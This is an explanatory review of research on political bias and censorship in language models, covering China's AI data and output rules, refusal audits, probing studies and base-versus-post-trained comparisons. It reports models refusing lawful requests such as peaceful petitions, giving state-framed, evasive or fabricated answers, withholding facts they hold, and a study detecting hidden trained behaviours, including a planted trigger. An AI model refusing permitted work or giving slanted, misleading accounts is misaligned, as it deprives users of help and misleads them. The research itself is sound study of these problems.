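Comparing simplified with traditional Chinese involves much less translation than comparing Chinese with English. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high in both scripts and in English.

They turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions by removing names, places and dates. For instance, a story about a factory laying off 500 workers might become a question about the social effects of layoffs. Each model answered every question in both scripts and in English, which gave 7,200 answers. GPT-4o then checked the answers for Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment.

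DeepSeek-R1's answers contained much more of both than o3-mini-high's. Its rates were highest in simplified characters, lower in traditional ones and close to zero in English. It sometimes answered questions written in traditional characters with simplified ones. The propaganda also appeared in answers about culture and everyday life, where readers are less likely to expect it.

The rates depend on a low threshold. GPT-4o scored five features of each answer from 0 to 3, including its use of slogans and its treatment of dissent, and a score of 1 on any feature was enough for the answer to count as propaganda. This meant an OpenAI model was judging another OpenAI model against a Chinese competitor. Its classifications were right about 80% of the time in a pilot test, and one person checked a sample of the later ones. The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University.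 Unlike Waight and colleagues, they did not translate the answers first to hide the original language from GPT-4o.

The near-absence of propaganda in English seems to conflict with Waight and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of their questions about China, in English as well as in Chinese. The difference in results is probably due to the type of question. Waight and colleagues asked about China directly, whereas a general question about layoffs need not involve any country. In simplified Chinese, China is the natural example, which gives the model an opportunity to praise it, but a model answering in English may never mention China.

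The difference between the scripts is consistent with an effect of the corpus, since mainland media use simplified characters. It is equally consistent with the model adjusting its answers to the reader's likely location, or with post-training that concentrated on simplified Chinese. Comparing two scripts reduces the problem of translation, but it doesn't rule out these other explanations.

### A small gap can hide a strong slant

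DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China differ only slightly between Chinese and English. In *Model Audit*, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 59% of comparisons. The gap is small because the model's English answers already favour China strongly. In English, it describes China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan.

In *Cross-Model Audit*, also on the project's website, Waight and colleagues therefore compare different models with one another. They use a Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each combination of a model and a language gets a strength s, and the chance that the answer from i is judged more favourable than the answer from j is

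s(i) ÷ (s(i) + s(j))

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks first for favourability to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. It would rank as more favourable than an average model in about 98% of comparisons. A user who only compared its Chinese and English answers could easily mistake it for one of the more neutral models.

A large gap is also ambiguous, since a relative score can't show whether the Chinese answer is too favorable or the English one too critical.

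A gap that remains under blind judging and after refusals are excluded is good evidence that a model treats a political subject differently depending on the language. The link with press freedom makes state media a likely part of the cause, and the Llama experiment shows how state media could produce such a gap. But an audit of finished models in two languages measures only the combined effect of pretraining and post-training.

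## Refusals and approved answers in Chinese-made models

An audit of a finished model is hardest to interpret when the developer is Chinese, because the state has already shaped the training text and also regulates which text companies may use and what their models may say.

### Rules for both training text and answers

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu describe them as an extension of China's existing censorship system, in which companies police their own platforms and the government can fine or close companies that don't. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It bans, among other things, content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. If a service could sway public opinion or help people mobilise, the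 company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before release. The CAC reported that 238 services completed this filing in 2024.

The Measures require a company to make sure its training data is lawful and to prevent illegal output by screening content and retraining the model.

Two national standards, in force since 1 November 2025, give the details. The one on training text is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). Its target is "illegal and unhealthy information", a category that covers 29 risks. Some are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and others are ordinary concerns such as discrimination and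 breaches of privacy. For pretraining, the main requirements are:

- The developer checks a sample from each source. If more than 5% of it contains illegal or unhealthy information, the developer may not use that source.
- The developer filters all the text before training, using keywords, classifiers or human checks, and builds separate tools for each language.
- Text in each language comes from several sources, each supplying at least 1%.
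- If the developer uses foreign text, the same batch of training must also include a "reasonable" proportion of domestic text.
- In a final test, at least 96% of a random sample of 4,000 items must pass a human check. At least 98% of a larger sample, a tenth of all the data, must pass an automatic one.

The 5% rule can remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pages from a foreign newspaper's website and finds that 60 criticise the Party in ways that count as illegal. That is 6%, so the developer has to drop the whole site, including the pages about sport and cooking. If taken literally, the 1% rule would limit the text in each language to 100 sources, which favours large sites and ready-made collections over small independent ones.

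The Chinese term translated as "foreign" covers anything from outside the mainland, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to a note by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates such documents. A developer who trains on Taiwanese web pages therefore has to balance them with mainland ones. CSET also translated an earlier draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), and observed that the draft's idea of safety included censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

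The same two agencies issued the standard on answers, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It repeats the 5% rule for training text and suggests post-training on specially labelled safety data. It also describes how to test the finished model with questions in every language the service supports.

| Test | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Result needed |
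|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the listed risks | 2,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The questions in the last row have to cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Testers draw at least 300 of them, and the model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300. The model therefore has to answer many of these questions rather than refuse everything about China, and its answers must not harm the national image. The easiest way for a developer to pass both tests is probably to teach the model approved answers.

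The "GB/T" in the standards' numbers marks them as recommended, not compulsory, and CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while companies are releasing models so quickly. But the standard on answers is meant to support the filing process, which is compulsory for many services. The CAC has also enforced the rules directly. Pan and Xu quote its report that, during a 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI, BaiChuan stopped using questionable sources of training text and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. In the same campaign, the company 360 improved the software it uses to block politically sensitive content.

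### How often nine models refused

Pan and Xu tested nine models with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Thirty covered less sensitive subjects.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers held 100 separate conversations with each model (fewer with Baidu's Ernie Bot) and asked every question once per conversation, in random order. They classified short replies containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals. This method matched human and model judgements more than 90% of the time. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

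| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60.23% | 8.32% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | About 8% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

Even ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, did so more than three times as often as any American model. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

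The results for accuracy are less clear. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. By this measure BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well as the GPT models. But a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to be wrong. If the percentages are shares of all replies, BaiChuan was completely wrong in

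8.32 ÷ (100 − 60.23) ≈ 21%

of the cases where it did answer. The same calculation gives about 9% for ChatGLM and 34% for DeepSeek.

Pan and Xu sort the inaccurate answers into three patterns. In refutation, the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and added that everyone should obey the law. In avoidance, the model leaves out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, one did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote instead that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. In fabrication, the model makes something up, as when one described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

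These patterns don't show what caused them. The phrase about managing the internet is standard official wording, which a model could have learned from its corpus or from examples in post-training. The developer could have deliberately trained the model to give the false answer about Liu. Pan and Xu acknowledge in a note that the answer could also be a bad guess by a model whose training data contained almost nothing about him.

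### Could training text explain the refusals?

One of Pan and Xu's two main arguments against explaining their results by training text alone compares refusals in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese. They do, but for each model this difference is much smaller than the difference between Chinese-made and foreign models.

That argument works only if Chinese and foreign developers train on similar English text, and they may not. A developer who follows the current standard will also filter English text and drop foreign sources that fail the 5% test, so the resulting model would have gaps in both languages. The Llama experiment also showed that Chinese training text can affect answers in other languages, which would narrow the difference between languages further. The corpus could therefore have a large effect even if a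 model's answers differ little between languages.

The detailed standards are too recent to have shaped the 2023 models, though. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an earlier version of the rules on services, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 came out but after the other three Chinese models. In 2023 the developers of those three models had only the general duty to use lawful data.

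The other argument is that Chinese and foreign models differed much less on the 30 less sensitive questions. This is good evidence against several other explanations, such as Chinese developers having less computing power or Chinese users preferring more cautious chatbots, because either should have produced differences on these questions as well.

The models' better performance on less sensitive topics is poor evidence against the explanation that they refuse because their training data lacks text on a subject. Pan and Xu confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about it, so a censored corpus contains plenty of text on these topics. A model that refused only because of missing text would also do better on them.

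A third clue is that ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models that predates the Measures, refused least. Pan and Xu call this suggestive. But ChatGLM is a single model, and unlike the others, it came out of academic research, which may have made its developers less cautious.

The wording of the refusals is stronger evidence that developers caused many of them. ChatGLM's refusals included an apology and an explanation that, "as an AI assistant", it could provide only objective information. People rarely write such sentences on web pages, so a model is much more likely to learn them in post-training. Some refusals also concern subjects on which text is plentiful. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Guidebooks to the Great Wall are not censored, so an overly broad filter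 explains this refusal better than a gap in the corpus.

A few refusals may still be honest, because the phrases that Pan and Xu searched for include "I do not know", so a short admission of ignorance counts as a refusal. They may also have missed restrictions that exist only in the consumer products, because they used the models through programming interfaces. Ernie Bot's app, for instance, sometimes ends a conversation by suggesting a change of topic and then deletes the whole exchange.

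### Approved answers in place of refusals

A model can also follow the official line without refusing to answer. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) examined whether models that respond differently to sensitive topics also differ in whether they recognise them.

To find out, Frank used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict what kind of question a model is processing from the numbers inside the model. Frank trained probes to separate 24 questions on subjects sensitive in China from 24 matched questions on other subjects. The probes classified every question correctly in all nine models, but this result is uninformative because probes also perfectly separated food questions from technology questions, and even questions with randomly shuffled labels. Each question produces thousands of numbers, so with only 48 questions a classifier can always find a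 pattern that fits.

A better test is to train the probe on five sensitive topics and try it on a sixth. A probe that has only memorised the first five should fail. The probes were right 94% to 100% of the time in the eight models tested this way. Frank picked each model's best layer after seeing the results, which inflated some scores. GLM-4-9B, for example, scored 95% at its best layer but averaged 79% across its middle layers. Still, these models represent politically sensitive questions differently from ordinary ones. So does Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which scored 99%, so this difference is not itself a sign of censorship.

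The models' responses to sensitive questions varied much more. Frank asked four of them 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese, and human reviewers classified 32 answers from each model, two per question. An answer could belong to more than one category.

| Model | Refusal | State framing | Accurate | Wrong facts | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 0% | 94% | 3% | 22% | 12% |
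| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 0% | 34% | 41% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0% | 9% | 34% | 19% | 59% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 12% | 0% | 88% | 0% | 3% |

When GLM-4-9B answered, it was accurate with few exceptions, while Qwen gave the Communist Party's version of events in 30 of its 32 answers. Yet a count of refusals alone would rank GLM-4-9B as the most censored of the four models and show no censorship in Qwen or DeepSeek. Users can at least see from a refusal that something is missing, but they may have no reason to look further after reading a fluent official account.

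The sample is small, and hostile questions may provoke official replies more often than neutral ones would. A second reviewer agreed with the first about all the refusals and about most of the answers that used state framing. The two reviewers often disagreed about which answers were evasive, so that column is the least reliable.

Alibaba's models also changed over time. On the same 16 questions, Qwen2.5-7B refused once by an automatic count, and its successor Qwen3-8B refused four times. Two versions of Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, refused none. A model judge also rated how closely the answers followed the Party's account, from 1 to 5. The average for answers that weren't refusals rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5. On matching questions about Western history, such as the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio, the models scored about 1.

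The exact scores deserve little weight. In another part of the study, a model judge from the same company labelled 43 answers as evading the question in the Party's favour, but a human agreed about only 14. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short stock replies that the judge also considered refusals, so refusals had not entirely disappeared. Refusals also rose before they fell, so four models from one company don't establish a steady trend. However, the national standard does push developers towards fewer refusals, since it limits them on many questions about China.

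Frank also found a clear case of a model withholding information it has. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Missing training text can't easily explain these refusals, because the model gave the facts in English. Its restrictions were much stronger in Chinese than in English.

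Microsoft's model also refused some of the Chinese questions, but only aggressive ones, such as those calling Xi Jinping a dictator. Some Chinese models refused even a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square.

A wider test of 46 models shows how much small samples can mislead. With eight sensitive questions about China and eight matching ones about other countries, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 appeared to censor the China questions more often, by 88 percentage points. With 32 of each, the difference fell to 9 points. Baidu's Ernie appeared to censor the China questions less often in the small sample, by 50 points, but more often in the larger one, by 74. Of the 38 models that gave usable results, 29 treated the two sets about equally, including GPT-5.4, Gemini and the Claude models tested. The four with large differences were Ernie, Qwen3-8B, Amazon's Nova, which was a surprise, and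 a model from the Chinese company Meituan.

Frank concludes that post-training leaves a model's knowledge in place but changes how the model uses it. The evidence supports this well for refusals like GLM-Z1's. It is weaker for state framing, which a model could have learned in pretraining from the official wording common in Chinese web text. Frank did not compare the models' answers with those of their base versions, so the study doesn't show how much of the 94% was there before post-training. The same uncertainty applies to the very favourable answers about China that Waight and colleagues got from DeepSeek-R1.

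### What censors remove and what models refuse

If Chinese developers are carrying out state censorship, their models should refuse the kinds of content that state censors remove. King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people act together. These included posts that supported the government, since people who gather to praise a policy still learn how to organize.

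Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested models for the same pattern. They wrote 216 requests from an imaginary citizen, all of them lawful and peaceful, and varied three things:

- **Purpose:** The citizen wants help organising other people, for example in a petition or a strike, or wants help with solitary research and writing.
- **Opinion:** The citizen supports or opposes a government policy.
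- **Place:** The request concerns Chinese cities, cities in a foreign democracy, or invented towns.

The requests in each set differed only in the names of the cities and the government. A request about the minimum wage might mention Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or the fictional Riverton and Oakvale. The researchers sent the requests in English to four recent Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones.

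| Place in the request | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Changing the place names to Chinese ones raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

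This is better evidence against a gap in the corpus as the explanation than anything in Pan and Xu's comparison. Organising a petition takes much the same knowledge in Wuhan as in Lyon, and the models plainly had it. Their training text also contained nothing about petitions in Riverton, which doesn't exist, yet they usually helped with those. The corpus could still matter if a model had learned from Chinese text that people avoid discussing protests in Chinese cities.

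The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, although no Chinese regulator required them to. Some of the Chinese models' 62-point difference might therefore exist without China's rules. Perhaps the American models' post-training taught them that organising a protest in China can put the user in danger.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often (59.7%) than requests for solitary work (32.6%). This held for supporters of the government too, as it did with the censors.

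| Request | Solitary work refused | Organising refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

On average, organising raised refusals by 27 points and opposition raised them by 15. In a control set of non-political requests, such as help with a charity book drive, organising raised refusals by only 8 points. The models therefore seem to restrict political organising in particular, as the censors do. American models showed a similar pattern, about half as strong.

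The models' refusals only partly match what the censors do, though. According to the earlier research, the state tolerates a good deal of criticism, partly because it learns from complaints where officials are failing. The Chinese models refused more than 40% of requests that criticised a policy without organising anyone, even though they could tell these apart from requests about organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to label the same requests instead of carrying them out, the three that completed the task labelled such criticism correctly 95.2% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to label most of the requests about political organising in China.

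A likely explanation for the extra refusals is that the developer bears the risk. The government can learn from a citizen's complaint, but a developer gains nothing by letting its model help write one and may face a penalty if a regulator objects. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one possibility, along with two others: training models to refuse other harmful requests may have made them refuse political ones too, and the training text may have contributed. Their experiment can't separate these causes.

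When the researchers repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese, refusals again gave way to less visible deflections. The effect of organising was almost the same as in English, at 29 points, but the effect of naming Chinese cities was about 42 points smaller. Deflections, such as recommending official channels or hedging so heavily that the reply gave no real help, made up 23% of replies in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap between Chinese and foreign cities, though it remained smaller than in English.

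Liu and colleagues also compared how often models refused openly harmful requests, both political, such as rigging an election, and non-political, such as breaking into a computer. The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones, and this gap was 18 points larger for the political requests. But randomly relabelling the models as Chinese or American produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the original difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. Overall refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of models and requests. Changing only the city names within a request avoids that problem.

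## Comparing models before and after post-training

Frank, like Pan and Xu, tested only finished models. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version should show how much of the official line was there before post-training, because the two have the same pretraining. The studies that have tried this disagree. Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates geopolitical bias. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that models' political stances closely follow those in their training text, and that most base models already show this pattern.

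### Seven models and 28 pairs of countries

Bladon and Bent chose seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whose developers had released versions from before and after post-training. Three are Western (Mistral, Meta's LLaMA 3 and Google's Gemma 4) and four are Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Zhipu's GLM 4 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5). They wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries and filled in the country names from 28 pairs, such as China and the United States or China and Indonesia. In one scenario, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft, and the two governments disagree about whether it crossed the border by mistake.

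They scored each model in four steps:

1. They asked which country had acted more justifiably, with the countries as options A and B.
2. They read off the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next piece of text, without having it write an answer.
3. They took the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, known as the log-odds.
4. They swapped the order of the countries, repeated the test and averaged the results.

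Suppose a model gives China 60% and France 20% when China is option A, but 30% each when China is option B. The log-odds are ln(60 ÷ 20) = 1.1 and ln(30 ÷ 30) = 0, so the score is their average, 0.55. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

The models were also asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should pick the other country here, so the main analysis uses only the 31 scenarios in which the choice usually flipped. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model failed this check and was left out.

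The table gives the scores of the Chinese models for English prompts. The changes come from unrounded figures.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models moved the other way, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Since both versions of a model have the same pretraining, Bladon and Bent attribute these changes to post-training. Their strongest evidence is Qwen, where the odds it gives China rise from slightly below even to about 18 to 1 after post-training. They describe its base version as trained mainly on Chinese text, so that version should already have sided with China if a Chinese corpus were enough to make a model do so.

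The argument depends heavily on Qwen, the only one of the four Chinese models that clearly favoured China after post-training. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side, but seven coin tosses will produce at least six heads or at least six tails one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of each change gives a more convincing p-value of 0.032, and Qwen's change was the largest of the seven.

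The result also depends on which countries are compared. Yi favours China over the United States (+1.43) but disfavours it against five of the six other countries. Comparing only China and the United States would have made Yi look pro-China, although its overall score is negative.

Qwen's preference appeared across different wordings of the question, and an instruction to be neutral reduced it from 3.09 to 1.37 without removing it. Among eight invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, so the preference doesn't depend only on facts about real countries.

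But the preference almost vanished from Qwen's written answers. When Bladon and Bent had the models explain briefly and then choose, Qwen's choices averaged +0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, because it tended to choose option B whichever country that was. Its probabilities still leaned towards China (+0.84), but a user reading a batch of these answers would have seen little sign of that preference.

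The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, because each dispute has to make sense for any two countries. Chinese state media say the most about these subjects, so a base model that is neutral about an imaginary airspace dispute might not be neutral about them.

### The language gap before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent repeated the test in Chinese. If post-training also caused the difference between languages, switching to Chinese should move a post-trained model further towards China than it moves the base version. This calls for a difference of differences:

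extra shift = (Chinese score − English score after post-training) − (Chinese score − English score in the base model)

Chinese prompts moved Mistral's base version 0.60 towards China and its post-trained version 2.64, a difference of 2.04. Someone who tested only the post-trained model might attribute the whole 2.64 shift to post-training.

| Model | Base shift | Post-trained shift | Extra shift |
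|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | +0.60 | +2.64 | +2.04 |
| Yi | +0.22 | +0.88 | +0.66 |
| LLaMA 3 | +0.06 | +0.69 | +0.63 |
| Gemma 4 | +0.13 | +0.61 | +0.48 |
| GLM 4 | +0.81 | +0.25 | −0.56 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.32 | −0.47 | −0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.13 | −0.99 | −1.12 |

Across the seven models, Bladon and Bent calculate an average extra shift of +0.20 (p = 0.66). If post-training had no consistent effect on the language gap, an average at least this far from zero would still occur about two times in three. They accept that they can't show a general effect, but seven models that differ this much can't rule one out either. The figures in the table are compatible with a true average anywhere from about −0.8 to +1.2.

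The base models are more consistent. All seven shift towards China when the prompt is in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81. These figures fit a small corpus effect that is present before any post-training, though Bladon and Bent don't draw this conclusion. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, all seven would shift in the same direction about one time in 64.

The two largest shifts come from the two least reliable base models, which weakens this reading of the figures. Mistral's gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.04% in English, and GLM's may have already learned from instruction data. Without these two, the average shift falls from +0.32 to +0.17, and a shift of +0.17 changes the odds by about a fifth.

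The translation may also have contributed. Claude translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. A base model continues text in the style it is given, and text in Xinhua's style usually takes China's side. If this caused the shift, the corpus would still be the underlying cause, but a plainer translation might have produced a smaller shift. In a check on the post-trained Mistral, nearly all of the shift came from the language of the scenario, not the language of the question.

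### Political stances in open training data

Ceron and colleagues began by examining the public training data of three models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, four for pretraining and two for post-training, and used language models to classify the politics of each document.

In the pretraining data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. A smaller share of documents in OLMo 3's two post-training datasets was political (about 2.5%, compared with 5.4% in the pretraining data), but the imbalance was larger, with ratios of 6.28 and 4.46 to 1.

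They then gave each dataset a stance on eight policy issues, including social welfare, migration and the environment:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 60 documents support more welfare spending and 40 oppose it, the stance is (60 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.2. The study measured the models' stances using 239 statements, such as a call for free childcare, from voting advice websites in seven European countries. It collected 2,160 answers to each statement, using many different wordings.

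Comparing a model with its training data gives eight pairs of numbers, one per issue. The correlation between them, r, is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Across seven such comparisons, r averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3, r was already 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining corpus. After the first stage of post-training, r was 0.96 between the model and that stage's data.

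Eight issues are very few for estimating a correlation. Falcon's value of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's is 0.66, with an interval that includes zero, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. Five of the seven comparisons use versions of OLMo 3, so the average doesn't come from seven separate models.

Stances on the eight issues also tend to go together. Someone on the left will usually support welfare spending and environmental protection and oppose restrictions on migration. If a corpus and a model both lean left for any reason, their stances will correlate strongly. The four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never learned from almost as well as the one it was trained on.

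The study by Ceron and colleagues gives good evidence that models and their training text lean the same way politically, and that in OLMo 3 the lean exists before post-training. As they acknowledge, it can't show that changing the text would change the model by a particular amount. They also studied only English text and general policy issues, so their results don't measure the influence of any state.

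Post-training could have had a large effect despite the high correlation, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose a base model's stances on three issues are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, and post-training changes them to 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. Both versions have the same correlation with the corpus, but three-quarters of the final slant appeared in post-training. The pattern could therefore already exist in the base model, as Ceron and colleagues report, even if most of the bias came later, as Bladon and Bent report.

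### Developers and their countries

Comparing finished models from several countries is another way to look for the developer's influence. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the official UN languages that each model supports. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how positive its own description was. Asking for a description is closer to how people use chatbots than asking for a choice between A and B.

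Models' descriptions of political figures varied with both the language used and the developer's region. The same models described figures associated with support for China more favourably in Chinese, while Chinese-made models described China's critics less favourably than other models did. Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The figures that the American models described more favourably than the Chinese models did were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those that the Chinese models described more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

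That last comparison changes both the developer and the language, so it can't show how much each contributed. Buyl and colleagues argue from their separate comparisons that the different texts available in each language aren't the whole cause, and that developers' choices matter too. But those choices include which texts to train on, so a difference between Chinese and American models doesn't necessarily come from post-training. Pan and Xu's comparison has the same problem. Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes, and co-author Tijl De Bie adds in Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation.

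Later tests have found a weaker link with the developer's country, or none. *PowerBench* (2026) measured how often 24 models refused requests to shift power from one party to another, with the two sides of the US–China rivalry in opposing roles. American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' positions on UN resolutions with those of the five permanent members of the Security Council. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet were farthest from the United States, and DeepSeek was closest to France. That test gave the models no national role, so they may have supported resolutions simply because of their humanitarian language.

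A model's developer may be a better guide to its political leanings than its country of origin. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested how unequally models treat the two sides of international conflicts. Two of Alibaba's large Qwen3.5 models scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on conflicts involving China than on others, while no other model's scores differed by more than 0.55. Alibaba's models also stood out in Bladon and Bent's test and in Frank's. But Buyl and colleagues found an earlier Qwen model more internationally oriented than Baidu's, so how one company's models compare with others also depends on the test.

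### Differences inside Qwen

Post-training might change how a model processes a subject without making the change obvious in a short answer. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for such changes in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while reading a prompt. For Qwen2.5, the method works like this:

1. Take the post-trained version and a copy of the base version.
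2. Train the copy until its activations match those of the post-trained version on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Give both models 5,180 new prompts, sorted by subject into 518 groups of ten.
4. For each group, measure how far apart the activations still are.

Matching the models on ordinary prompts gives the copy the general effects of post-training, such as answering in the style of an assistant. Any large remaining difference should come from how post-training changed the model's handling of particular subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude write the prompts without telling it which hidden behaviours they were looking for.

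The group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518 groups. Its difference was 4.4 standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts by one measure and 3.6 by another. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2, where the China group fell below the average. Post-training therefore doesn't always produce such a difference.

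The researchers call the signal "modest". They had secretly trained another model in the study to quote Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and it scored above 40 on the prompts that triggered that behavior. An early DeepSeek model gave a weaker result than Qwen on China.

The paper's limitations section rules out conclusions about intent. Comparing two versions of a model can't show whether Alibaba installed a behaviour deliberately or whether it was a side effect of post-training. An appendix states with high confidence that the behaviour was deliberate, but the experiment provides no information about the company's aims.

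The distance between two sets of activations also doesn't show which way the answers shifted politically. A large value could mean that post-training made them more favourable to the Party, more evasive or merely more cautious. And the method can't detect a slant that both versions share. If Qwen's corpus had already taught the base version to praise the Party and post-training didn't change this, the activations would match and the score would be low. The result is good evidence that post-training changed how Qwen handles these topics, but it doesn't measure any slant the base version already had.

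### Why base models are hard to question

All these comparisons assume that a test works equally well on a model before and after post-training. This is doubtful, since base models often fail to answer. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of models as substitutes for human annotators, the largest Gemma 3 base model responded to only 19 of 120 items.

Random answers can hide a preference. Suppose a base model follows the question only 10% of the time, and then picks China in 80% of cases. The rest of the time, it chooses at random. Overall it picks China in

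0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%

of cases, which looks neutral. If post-training does nothing except teach the model to follow every question, the figure rises to 80%. The preference would seem to come from post-training, although it was there all along. Six of Bladon and Bent's seven base models gave "A" and "B" nearly all of the probability, but a model can choose a letter without having followed the scenario.

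Strong but opposing preferences can also cancel out in an average. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster, but it called abortion access a right. It wrote about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice, and about the ACLU, a civil liberties group, in the first person plural. The post-trained version mostly summarised several points of view.

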